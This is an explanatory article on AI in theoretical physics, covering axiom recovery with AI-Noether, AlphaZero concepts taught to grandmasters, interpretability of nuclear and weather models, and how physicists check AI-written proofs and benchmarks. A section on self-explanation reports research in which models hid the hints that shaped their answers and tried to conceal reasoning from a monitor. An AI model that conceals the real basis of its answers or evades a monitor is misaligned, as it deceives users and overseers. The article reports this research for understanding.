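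| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fd² = Gm₁m₂ | F is the pull of gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance. |
| C = m₂d₂ω² | C is the force needed to keep the second body on its circle at a rate of revolution ω. |
| F = C | Gravity supplies that force. |
| ωp = 1 | A faster rate of revolution means a shorter period. |
| m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ | The heavier body is closer to the centre of mass. |

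In these units, Kepler's law is d³ = G(m₁ + m₂)p². Now remove the first axiom, so that nothing in the theory describes how gravity depends on mass or distance. The other axioms still give two useful equations. Since F = C = m₂d₂ω² and ωp = 1,

Fp² = m₂d₂

Adding m₁d₂ to both sides of the last axiom gives

m₁d = (m₁ + m₂)d₂

Multiply Kepler's law by F and use these two equations in turn:

Fd³ = G(m₁ + m₂)Fp² = G(m₁ + m₂)m₂d₂ = Gm₁m₂d

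Moving everything to one side gives

d(Fd² − Gm₁m₂) = 0

Either the two bodies are in the same place or Fd² = Gm₁m₂, which is the missing law of gravity.

The program started from a longer polynomial for Kepler's law and split the solutions into four pieces. Three were physically meaningless because they had no forces and at least one body had no mass. The fourth had ten equations, and the program returned only one of them, the law of gravity. The program took about a tenth of a second.

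Kepler's law can also be derived from another equation on the list, d₁d² = Gm₂p², together with the centre-of-mass axiom. Srivastava and colleagues' claim that no other equation on the list works is therefore too strong. But the program correctly left this equation out, because it is little more than Kepler's law rewritten, and adding it to the theory would amount to assuming the answer.

### How often the method succeeded

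Srivastava and colleagues tested AI-Noether on nine sets of axioms, including those for time dilation, escape velocity and the flow of liquid through a pipe. They removed one axiom at a time and checked whether the program could recover it. By their detailed count, the program recovered the missing axiom in 52 of 54 cases.

Both failures involved the Hall effect, a voltage that appears across a current-carrying conductor in a magnetic field. One axiom the program failed to recover gives the number of charges as their density times the volume, and the other gives the volume as length times height times depth. If the target was the same Hall formula that AI-Hilbert had derived, neither axiom is needed to derive it, so the program could not have recovered them from the formula.

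The program did much worse when more axioms were missing. When the researchers removed two or three at once in six of the systems, it found an explanation in 37 of 100 cases. For time dilation, it succeeded with six of ten pairs of missing axioms but only two of ten triples.

Even when the program finds an equation that completes the derivation, it may not recover the original axioms. When the researchers removed both F = C and ωp = 1 from the Kepler system, the program returned Fp² = m₂d₂, which combines the two missing axioms with the known formula for C. This equation is enough to derive Kepler's law, but it doesn't show that it rests on two separate facts. Srivastava and colleagues expect that recovering several axioms will usually take several formulas about different phenomena.

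These tests are also easier than research, because the researchers began with a short list of axioms they knew to be sufficient and removed a few. A physicist with an unexplained formula doesn't know how many assumptions are missing, or whether the ones they have are right. The most recent law tested, on how light affects the Hall effect in semiconductors, dates from 2019. *SynPAT* (Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of test cases, using a program that generates consistent sets of axioms and matching data.

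### Why a recovered axiom may be false

AI-Noether finds equations that would be enough to explain a formula, and there may be several. When the researchers removed ωp = 1, the candidates included ωp = −1, because the derivation uses only the square of ωp. A physicist can rule out a negative period immediately, but other choices are harder. In an abstract example with two axioms, Srivastava and colleagues list six pairs of equations that each explain the same formula. One sets a quantity to zero, which would be absurd for a pendulum's mass but might be reasonable for a temperature in Celsius.

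The method also relies on the remaining axioms being correct. Suppose that friction always cancels a fixed share of the push on the cart, so that the data give Ft = 1.1mv. If the program's axioms include F = ma but not the link between acceleration and speed, the same algebra gives at = 1.1v. This is false, because a cart with steady acceleration from rest has speed v = at by definition. The error comes from F = ma, which ignores friction.

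The program can help to find a wrong axiom that contradicts the formula, but only if the formula is right. In the time-dilation test, the researchers replaced the axiom that light has a constant speed with a Newtonian one, in which light picks up extra speed from its source. That axiom implies that moving clocks keep normal time, so it conflicts with Einstein's formula. They then removed each axiom in turn, and the program found usable solutions only when they removed the Newtonian one. It returned six candidates, including the correct axiom and a version with the wrong sign.

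A formula fitted to real data is seldom exactly right. The tests of AI-Noether started from exact laws, but AI-Descartes had found 0.9967m₁ + m₂ where Kepler's law has m₁ + m₂. Putting that fitted formula through the same steps gives

Fd²(m₁ + m₂) = Gm₁m₂(0.9967m₁ + m₂)

In this formula the two masses play slightly different roles, whereas in Newton's law they play the same one. To recover Newton's law, someone has to decide that 0.9967 should be 1. Rounding is reasonable here because the fitted formula misses some of the measured periods by about 0.5% anyway, but in a new field a small departure from 1 might be a real effect, and the discovery itself.

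A recovered axiom remains a hypothesis until physicists use it to predict something else. An inverse-square law of gravity, for example, also predicts the pull between two heavy balls in a laboratory.

### Calculus and computing time

Many equations in physics aren't polynomial. Some can be made polynomial. Squaring removes the square root from Kepler's law, and people can replace sin θ and cos θ with two quantities whose squares add up to 1. But the equation for a pendulum also contains a rate of change, and getting the period from it takes calculus. AI-Hilbert derived the law for flow through a pipe only after the researchers assumed a simple form for the liquid's speed, which let the computer work out the derivatives beforehand. Srivastava and colleagues leave equations with rates of change to future work.

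Computing time is another limit. On a laptop, AI-Noether needed 0.1 seconds per test for Kepler's law and 11 seconds for the Hall effect, but larger problems can be far harder. AI-Hilbert derived the power that two orbiting bodies give off as gravitational waves on a machine with 640 GB of memory. The problem had 416,392 possible terms and took four hours to write into memory and less than seven seconds to solve. Cory-Wright and colleagues could not get AI-Hilbert to handle more than 15 variables when they also allowed multipliers of degree 20 or higher, in which the powers in a single term add up to 20 or more.

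The step in which AI-Noether splits the solutions gets harder too. *Algebraic Study of Discrete Imsetal Models* (2026) applies the same kind of splitting to equations from statistics. The software finished less often as the number of variables grew, and it never finished for the more complicated relations.

### Missing facts in ordinary language

Language models can look for missing assumptions without turning them into polynomials. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, includes tests in which a model gets facts, rules and a statement that doesn't follow from them, and has to name a single fact that would make the statement provable. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve this kind of reasoning. In one of its tasks, the missing fact may prove or disprove the statement.

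This is the same task as AI-Noether's, but with simple facts stated in words instead of equations. One test in the survey requires every fact that would work, which is closer to what a physicist needs than a test that accepts any one of them. A language model's list may be incomplete, though, and someone still has to check that each suggestion makes the statement provable.

A harder kind of abduction introduces an idea that the existing theory has no terms for. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that generative AI has no mechanism for this, using Einstein's general relativity as the test case. AI-Noether doesn't provide one, because it can combine only quantities already in its equations. When the researchers removed both the law of gravity and F = C, the symbol F disappeared from the Kepler system. The program returned Cd² = Gm₁m₂, which has the right form, but nothing in it identifies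 C as a pull between the two bodies.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that such inferences depend on a representation that makes the relevant structure easy to compute with. AI-Noether's success with polynomials supports this, since a missing axiom that is hard to spot in a list of physical laws can become a simple factor in an equation. The paper also describes "identity abduction", the proposal that two apparently different structures are the same. Krenn did something similar when he recognised that MELVIN's two-crystal design was equivalent to one with more crystals.

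## Can people learn what a large model knows?

People can learn some of what a large model knows. Four of the world's best chess players got better at finding a program's moves after studying examples that researchers had picked out from inside the program. Physicists studying a network trained on atomic nuclei found a rule in it that their field had forgotten. In both cases, most of what the network had learned remained unexplained.

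Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the chess study, chose this limited aim deliberately. In 2018 Kim showed that popular methods for interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks worked. According to *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a summary of the excerpt from Huckins's book in the Russian newspaper Взгляд, Kim went through a crisis, then gave up on describing whole networks and tried to pass on at least part of their knowledge.

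An older proposal, microscope AI, has a similar aim but adds a safety argument. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that people could train a network to make predictions, study what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. They would not have to follow the network's advice or let it act. But the proposal works only if researchers can extract knowledge they don't already have. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that scientists should extract new hypotheses from trained models. It says they should test these by experiment like any others, because a pattern in the data may not hold in the world.

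### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many human concepts inside it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts unfamiliar to people.

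AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each position in a continuation, its network computes long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for weights, one for each number in a list, that gave the preferred continuation a higher weighted total at every step.

Suppose each list had only three numbers, which were 4, 1 and 7 in the preferred continuation and 4, 3 and 2 in a rejected one. The weights 0, 0 and 1 would work, because they give the preferred continuation the higher total, 7 against 2. Many other weights would work too, so the method chooses those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. Each set of weights is a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's plan increases. If a plan works by preventing something, the preferred continuation must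 have the lower total instead.

The team started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas the program had learned late in training. Many of the candidate ideas were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them out.

Next, the researchers checked whether a weaker network could learn each concept. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan followed the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

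The last filter tested for novelty. The team ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and recorded the patterns of activity. In one layer, they counted 8,269 independent patterns for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. They tried to rebuild each concept from each set of patterns, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave a closer match. This removed another 27.1% of the concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived. Passing the filter shows that a concept is unusual in human games, which is good but indirect evidence that people don't know it.

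Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then took a three-stage test. Each first attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without being given names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

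| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6%, which would be right for 7 of 16. The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But by the usual formula, that average and those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

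Four players is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might start looking for surprising moves. The researchers accept that this could explain part of the gain, although they think players this experienced already look for such moves. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the team could have tested this by also giving each one new puzzles based on another player's concepts. If the players had improved just as much on those, the lessons would have taught them a general habit rather than the particular concepts.

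The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later it gave up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White would have been losing if Black's king had not been weakened. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

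Even so, nobody can say exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but say this description may be incomplete. They also measured how it relates to concepts that already have names, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. A grandmaster can apply a concept without a definition. Similarly, players have become stronger by studying chess engines, although Asimov Press points out that they can't fully understand how the engines play.

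A physicist usually needs more than the ability to solve problems. Kim acknowledges that a scientist would hardly be satisfied without being able to explain the method to colleagues, and that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. A chess player can also check whether a lesson worked by comparing a move with AlphaZero's, whereas a physicist may need a new experiment.

A model's most valuable knowledge may also be the hardest for people to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it a strong player.

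### A forgotten rule about atomic nuclei

Physicists have an advantage over chess players in that they can often write what they find as an equation. In nuclear physics, they also have a good formula to compare a network with. It gives the binding energy of a nucleus, the energy needed to pull it apart completely, by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. For Z protons and N neutrons, with A = Z + N, the formula is

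E = aA − bA^(2/3) − cZ(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − d(N − Z)²/A + pairing

where physicists fit a, b, c and d to measurements. The first term grows with the volume of the drop. The next two allow for its surface and for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons are unequal, and the pairing term favours even numbers of each.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict binding energy and other properties of 3,363 nuclei without giving them the semi-empirical mass formula. They represented each possible number of protons or neutrons by a list of random values, which training then adjusted. When they plotted the three directions in which the trained lists varied most, the numbers lay in order along a helix. To find out how the network used the helix, they altered it and checked how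 the predictions changed. Stretching it shifted all the predicted binding energies, much as the formula's volume term does. Widening it made the predicted energy fall more steeply away from the most stable nuclei, which matches the formula's asymmetry term.

The network had also separated even numbers from odd ones, consistent with the pairing term. In its last layer before the output, the researchers found a staircase pattern that the liquid-drop formula doesn't contain. It closely resembled a correction from the shell model, in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

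Two findings suggest that the helix is real, although plots of this kind can show waves that aren't in the data. A few of the main directions were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy, and the helix appeared only when the training data included binding energies. The search for familiar terms was more limited, because the team compared the network's patterns with a list of terms from existing theory and could recognise only what was on it. They also used symbolic regression to turn the patterns into a formula, which was more accurate than the liquid-drop formula but harder to interpret.

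A follow-up by two of these researchers and a new co-author, *The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025), uses a simpler network trained only on binding energies to explain why a helix is useful. Distance along the helix's axis is proportional to the number of protons or neutrons, so adding two distances gives A. The fourth term depends mainly on the difference between N and Z, so the network can repeat the same arrangement along the whole axis, as the turns of a helix do.

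They then looked at the smaller corrections that made the network more accurate than the liquid-drop formula. Standard theory calculates such corrections with a simplified quantum model of all the particles in the nucleus. The network had found a much simpler approximation:

correction = F(Z) + G(N)

The correction is the sum of two parts, F, which depends only on the number of protons, and G, which depends only on the number of neutrons. This lets physicists work out a missing correction from its neighbours. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an existing model is off by 0.4 MeV (a unit of energy) for 50 protons and 71 neutrons, by 0.1 MeV for 51 and 70, and by 0.3 MeV for 51 and 71. For 50 and 70, the error should then be 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.2 MeV, because F(51) and G(71) cancel.

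The rule had already appeared in a 1969 paper by the physicist Robert Jaffe and four colleagues. Jaffe told the team that he had worked on it as an undergraduate. Nuclear physicists seem to have forgotten it since. The rule holds approximately because the energy levels of individual protons and neutrons change little between neighbouring nuclei. It fails near nuclei such as lead-208, in which the numbers of protons and neutrons are both magic.

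Richardson and colleagues used the rule to correct predictions with data from nearby nuclei. The best conventional model had a typical error of 0.28 MeV. Fitting the two-part correction to measured neighbours brought the error below 0.12 MeV, slightly better than the 0.13 MeV of their group's earlier and more complicated network. The improved model doesn't need a network. As the rule predicts, neighbours that share a proton or neutron number were useful, while diagonal neighbours, which share neither, gave no improvement on their own.

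This is the best example so far of physicists learning something useful from a trained network. The network had learned a regularity they already knew, and they found a better way to use it. The method cannot yet predict very unstable nuclei that nobody has measured, which is the most important problem, because the corrections need some measured nuclei nearby. The researchers say they would have struggled to recognise the rule without an architecture chosen partly to make the network interpretable. A later version of the network predicts the sizes of nuclei and the strength of a transition between their energy levels, but *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI* (2026) acknowledges that its authors do not yet know how the network makes these predictions.

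### Separating features in weather and fluid models

Researchers can't rely on such a convenient architecture when they study most large models. A single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list of numbers v from the original network as a sum of only a few:

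v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + b

Here each w is a feature, each α measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training doesn't specify what the features mean, so people have to work that out afterwards.

MacMillan and Ouellette applied the method to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). The layer they studied has 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on the globe. Their autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any one point. Some features tracked tropical cyclones, rain belts or the heating of deserts.

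Two features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. The researchers suspect that the model infers the ice from the weather, but they show only a correlation, and many other things also have a yearly cycle. An untrained copy of GraphCast also produced features with daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data contain those cycles, but its features matched real weather patterns less well. Some other features in the trained model followed its calculation grid and had little to do with the weather.

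The evidence for the cyclone feature is stronger. MacMillan and Ouellette scored it by a measure that combines how many of the cyclone points it catches with how many of the points it flags are correct. It scored 0.48 out of 1, while the best single number in the layer scored 0.01. When they increased the feature's activity during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, the storm became stronger, and when they reduced it, the storm became weaker. The storm kept roughly to its usual path and weakened over land, except at the largest increase, 50%, which made it grow unrealistically. At moderate settings, its winds and pressure also stayed in the balance that physics requires.

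So the feature affects the forecast, but the researchers aren't sure that it produces the balance, because later layers may correct an unphysical change. They hope that studying how features interact will reveal new physical mechanisms, but the features they identified match things meteorologists already knew. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) examines GraphCast's features in more detail, comparing them with the position, intensity and pressure structure of storms, which are also familiar quantities.

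The method worked less well on Walrus, a foundation model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation, from plasmas to ordinary fluids. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) tested the model on layers of fluid sliding past each other, which its training data included. They obtained 22,528 features from one layer of the model and ranked them by how closely they followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling.

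The best feature had a high correlation with enstrophy (0.85, where 1 is perfect), but about a tenth of all the features passed the test for a significant correlation. Many quantities in a fluid change together as it mixes, so a correlation with one of them is weak evidence that a feature represents it. Some features were active in similar places early in two different simulations, but the resemblance disappeared as the fluid evolved. The researchers found no stable match between the features and standard physical quantities. They also could not tell whether the cause was Walrus, their autoencoder or their choice of a single layer.

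An autoencoder's dictionary is not unique either. The cyclone study cites a paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". Similarly, physicists can describe the pendulum equally well with many different sets of variables. A feature is more convincing if it reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder, and if changing it has the effect they predicted.

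Features can be useful to engineers even if they reveal no new physics. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) uses such features to correct the timing of flow patterns in a network that imitates fluid simulations. So far, none of this work on weather and fluids has produced a new law or an unfamiliar physical quantity that other researchers have confirmed.

### Can a language model explain its own answers?

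When physicists ask a language model to explain a result, the answer will usually be clear, but it may not describe the computation that produced the result. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that justifications written after the fact can create a false sense of understanding, especially when they imitate human reasoning.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cite similar research on arithmetic as a reason to doubt that networks that get physics right must be using human concepts.

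Modern models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model uses it to produce what comes next, but it can still leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can omit the real source of an answer. In physics, that source might be a partly memorized paper with the same result.

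Written reasoning is probably more reliable on hard problems. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its text may play no part in producing the answer. But if a calculation is too long for the network to do in one go, the model has to store intermediate results in the text. Google DeepMind researchers found evidence for this in 2025. When they made tasks hard enough that models needed to write out their reasoning, the models were much less able to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the text.

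Researchers can test a step in a model's written reasoning by changing it and letting the model continue. If they replace an intermediate result with a wrong one and the final answer stays the same, the model either corrected the error or never relied on that step. Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2023 and found that the models' dependence on their written reasoning varied greatly by task.

A derivation can be valid even if it doesn't record how the model found the result. Human physicists also publish tidy arguments that leave out the guesses and false starts. A reader who checks every step of the addition above can confirm that 36 + 59 = 95, but would be wrong to use the method the model described to predict its mistakes on other sums.

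## How do physicists check a long derivation written by an AI?

Physicists look for tests that a wrong result would probably fail, then closely read the steps the result depends on. Reading alone is unreliable when the derivation is long. Suppose a derivation has 1,000 steps and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If exactly one step is wrong, a physicist who checks 100 steps at random has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

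Testing the final formula takes less work than checking every step, and it can reveal a slip made at any of them. Suppose an AI derives how a pendulum's period grows with its swing, and an algebra slip turns the correction factor 1 + θ₀²/16 into 1 + θ₀²/8. The wrong formula still has the right units, gives the correct period as the swing shrinks to zero, and gives the same period for a release from the left or the right, as symmetry requires. But for a 1 m pendulum released from 60°, it gives 2.281 s, while a computer simulation gives 2.153 s. The correct factor gives 2.144 s, and the remaining difference comes from the approximation. If the slip had produced a term in θ₀³ instead, the symmetry test would have caught it, because −θ₀ and θ₀ would have given different periods.

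Physicists can also ask a different AI model to look for mistakes. This takes little time, but different models can make the same mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents, which are language models with tools such as web search and programming, on research problems. For a problem about a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used published formulas that hold only in five dimensions. When the agents had no internet access, those two and a DeepSeek model all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. If one of them had checked another's work, it might well have missed the error.

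### A formula for gluons

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists describe a collision of gluons with an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on how its spin points relative to its motion. In the simplest approximation, called tree level, physicists often presumed that the amplitude for four or more gluons is zero if exactly one has minus helicity.

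Physicists usually show by counting vectors that a tree-level amplitude with only one minus-helicity gluon is zero. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarisation vector, and in every term of the amplitude, each of these vectors is in a dot product with another vector. Because only one gluon has minus helicity, physicists can choose the polarisation vectors so that the dot product of any two is zero. A nonzero term must therefore pair each polarisation vector with a momentum, but a tree-level diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta. With five gluons, there are five polarisation vectors and at most three momenta, so every term is zero.

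Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception to the usual argument that these amplitudes are zero. The convenient choice of vectors is impossible if the momenta line up in a special way that the paper calls half-collinear. This can't happen in ordinary spacetime, but it can in a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions, which theorists use as a tool. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the usual result of zero another way and then notes the exception.

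The physicists could calculate the amplitudes in the exceptional case, but the expressions were long, with 32 terms for six gluons. When one gluon decays into several others, though, the expressions shrink to short products. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula that continues the pattern to any number of gluons. For four gluons it gives

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃) × ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a combination of two gluons' momenta. Each bracket with its ½ equals 1, 0 or −1, so the amplitude does too. Every extra gluon adds one more bracket.

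An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula after running for 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* The physicists spent a week breaking the proof down, checking it by hand and writing the paper. They used the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds an amplitude from those for smaller groups of gluons. It gives the same answer as adding up all the diagrams.

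They also tested their results against rules that such amplitudes must obey. One rule says that the four-gluon amplitudes for the orders 1234, 1342 and 1423 add up to zero. Before the simplification, the amplitude is A₁₂₃₄ = ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄), and swapping the two labels on any s changes its sign. The sum is therefore

½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄) + ½(s₃₄s₂₁ + s₁₃s₄₂) + ½(s₄₂s₃₁ + s₁₄s₂₃)

The terms cancel in pairs, for instance s₁₂s₃₄ with s₃₄s₂₁, so the amplitude passes.

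An amplitude twice as large would also pass, so the physicists needed other tests. Steven Weinberg's soft theorem describes what happens to an amplitude as one gluon's energy falls to zero. When that gluon is gluon 4, the four-gluon amplitude must become the three-gluon amplitude multiplied by ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁). The three-gluon amplitude is ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃), so it is easy to see that the short formula passes this test and that a doubled version would fail.

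The published proof has three fairly short steps that a specialist can follow, so the formula was opaque only briefly. However, Guevara and colleagues say that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory is not yet understood, and the special alignment rules out a direct test with real gluons.

The team then asked ChatGPT to do the same research for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. It produced 110 pages in a day, according to Latent Space. In the resulting paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the general expression for five gravitons expands into 44 terms. Under certain conditions, it reduces to a product of three factors, which agrees with the paper's general formula for those conditions. An error in either calculation would probably have made the two results disagree.

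### A relation that physicists had missed

Balls poured into a box become rigid, or jam, once they are packed densely enough. Near that point, several quantities follow power laws. For example, the number of very small gaps between neighbouring balls varies as the gap size to the power −α, and the number of very weak contact forces varies as the force to the power θ. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues calculated such exponents for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where an exact theory is possible. Their equations contain three numbers, a, b and c. The computed values a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787 add to 1, and calculating more digits gave the same result, but the physicists couldn't prove that the sum is exactly 1.

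The relation matters because it leads to α = 1/(2 + θ), which other researchers had derived from the mechanical stability of the packing. *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) gave an independent argument for the same relation in a related problem, but still called for a more direct proof from the equations that define the exponents.

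Parisi and Zamponi (2026) obtained the proof in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* from Anthropic's Claude, in a conversation of 40 prompts. They first had Claude write a program to solve the equations and confirm the identity to high precision, and asked for a proof only at the end. They say the model, Opus 4.7, essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision.

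The proof uses two functions from the 2014 theory. One, p, is always positive, and the other, f, falls from 1 to 0. Claude multiplied the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrated it. After many cancellations, what remains is

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where D, N and K are integrals involving p and f. The 2014 theory already required D = 2N, because a jammed packing is on the edge of stability. The left side is therefore zero, so either K = 0 or a + b = 1. Since K is the integral of p × f(1 − f), it is positive as long as f stays between 0 and 1.

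The cancellations are laborious but routine to redo. An error would do the most damage in the step showing that f stays between 0 and 1. This step is more delicate because the same equation has other solutions in which f becomes negative. The proof excludes them by following f through the full theory, where f starts at 0 or 1 everywhere and can't leave the range between them.

Parisi and Zamponi checked the proof and pointed out some inconsistencies in an early version, which Claude corrected. They refined minor steps with a second Claude model, cut passages they found obscure and unnecessary, and published the whole conversation. They also list their assumptions, including that the full theory has the solution they need and that this solution approaches f near jamming. Numerical work supports these assumptions, but a mathematician would want them proved.

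They write that they missed the proof themselves because they were looking for a deep relationship between the two functions and neglected a simple approach whose success depends on many cancellations. A proof like this can be quick to check even if it is hard to find.

### When the human answer is wrong

Physicists often check an AI's answer by comparing it with a specialist's. Chandra and colleagues did this for the 50 unpublished problems that Suvrat Raju's team had collected. They asked for numerical answers to avoid arguments over whether two formulas are equivalent. The answer to one problem was originally a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material. They added specific values for the material and asked for the rate at two axion masses.

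GPT-6 Astra first scored nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans reports that the researchers then showed Astra the solutions written by leading specialists and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the specialists had made the mistakes. The specialists looked again, found subtle errors in their solutions and corrected them, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50. So about four or five of their 50 answers must have been wrong. The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and solving it required a loose reading of the question.

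Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty answers, now runs roughly one of his old papers through Astra each day. He says it returns comments on nearly every one.

This way of correcting the answers favours the AI. The specialists had a reason to recheck an answer only when Astra disagreed with it, so a wrong answer that Astra agreed with would still count as correct. The team also ran each agent only once on the full set, so a second run might give a slightly different score.

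*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the Yale audit that found only 12 real physics errors among 250 answers marked wrong. Those answers came from four of the six tests audited. Across all six, 19 of the 308 reported errors were model errors. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grading was. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. A question about a magnetic material didn't say which of two standard conventions to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

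For the four tests, the experts reviewed only questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so this audit too could mostly just raise the score. For the other two, they reviewed every question in the sample. The model itself caused 7 of the 58 errors recorded there, a higher but still small share.

These results make it unwise to treat a specialist's answer as the final standard, because specialists also make mistakes and, on well-posed problems of this kind, may now make them more often than the AI. When the two disagree, someone has to find the step where they first differ and use a derivation or a numerical test to determine which is right. Even when the answers match, the AI's reasoning may be wrong. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of tests based on published theoretical work, warns that numerical agreement doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid.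 Research questions may have no human answer to compare with, so Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, collected 82 unsolved problems whose decisive claims would be fairly easy to check if someone proposed a solution.

GPT-5.6-Sol's errors show what a checker should look for. In one problem, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. In another, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the landing points of an exploding projectile. The rule describes all the fragments at one moment, and they may land at different times. In a third, it copied a minus sign from a correct paper about a slightly different quantity. A reader who only checks whether each line follows from the last could miss all three errors. It helps more to compare the final quantity with the one the question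 asked for, and to look up the conditions each borrowed result requires.

### A disputed theory of quantum gravity

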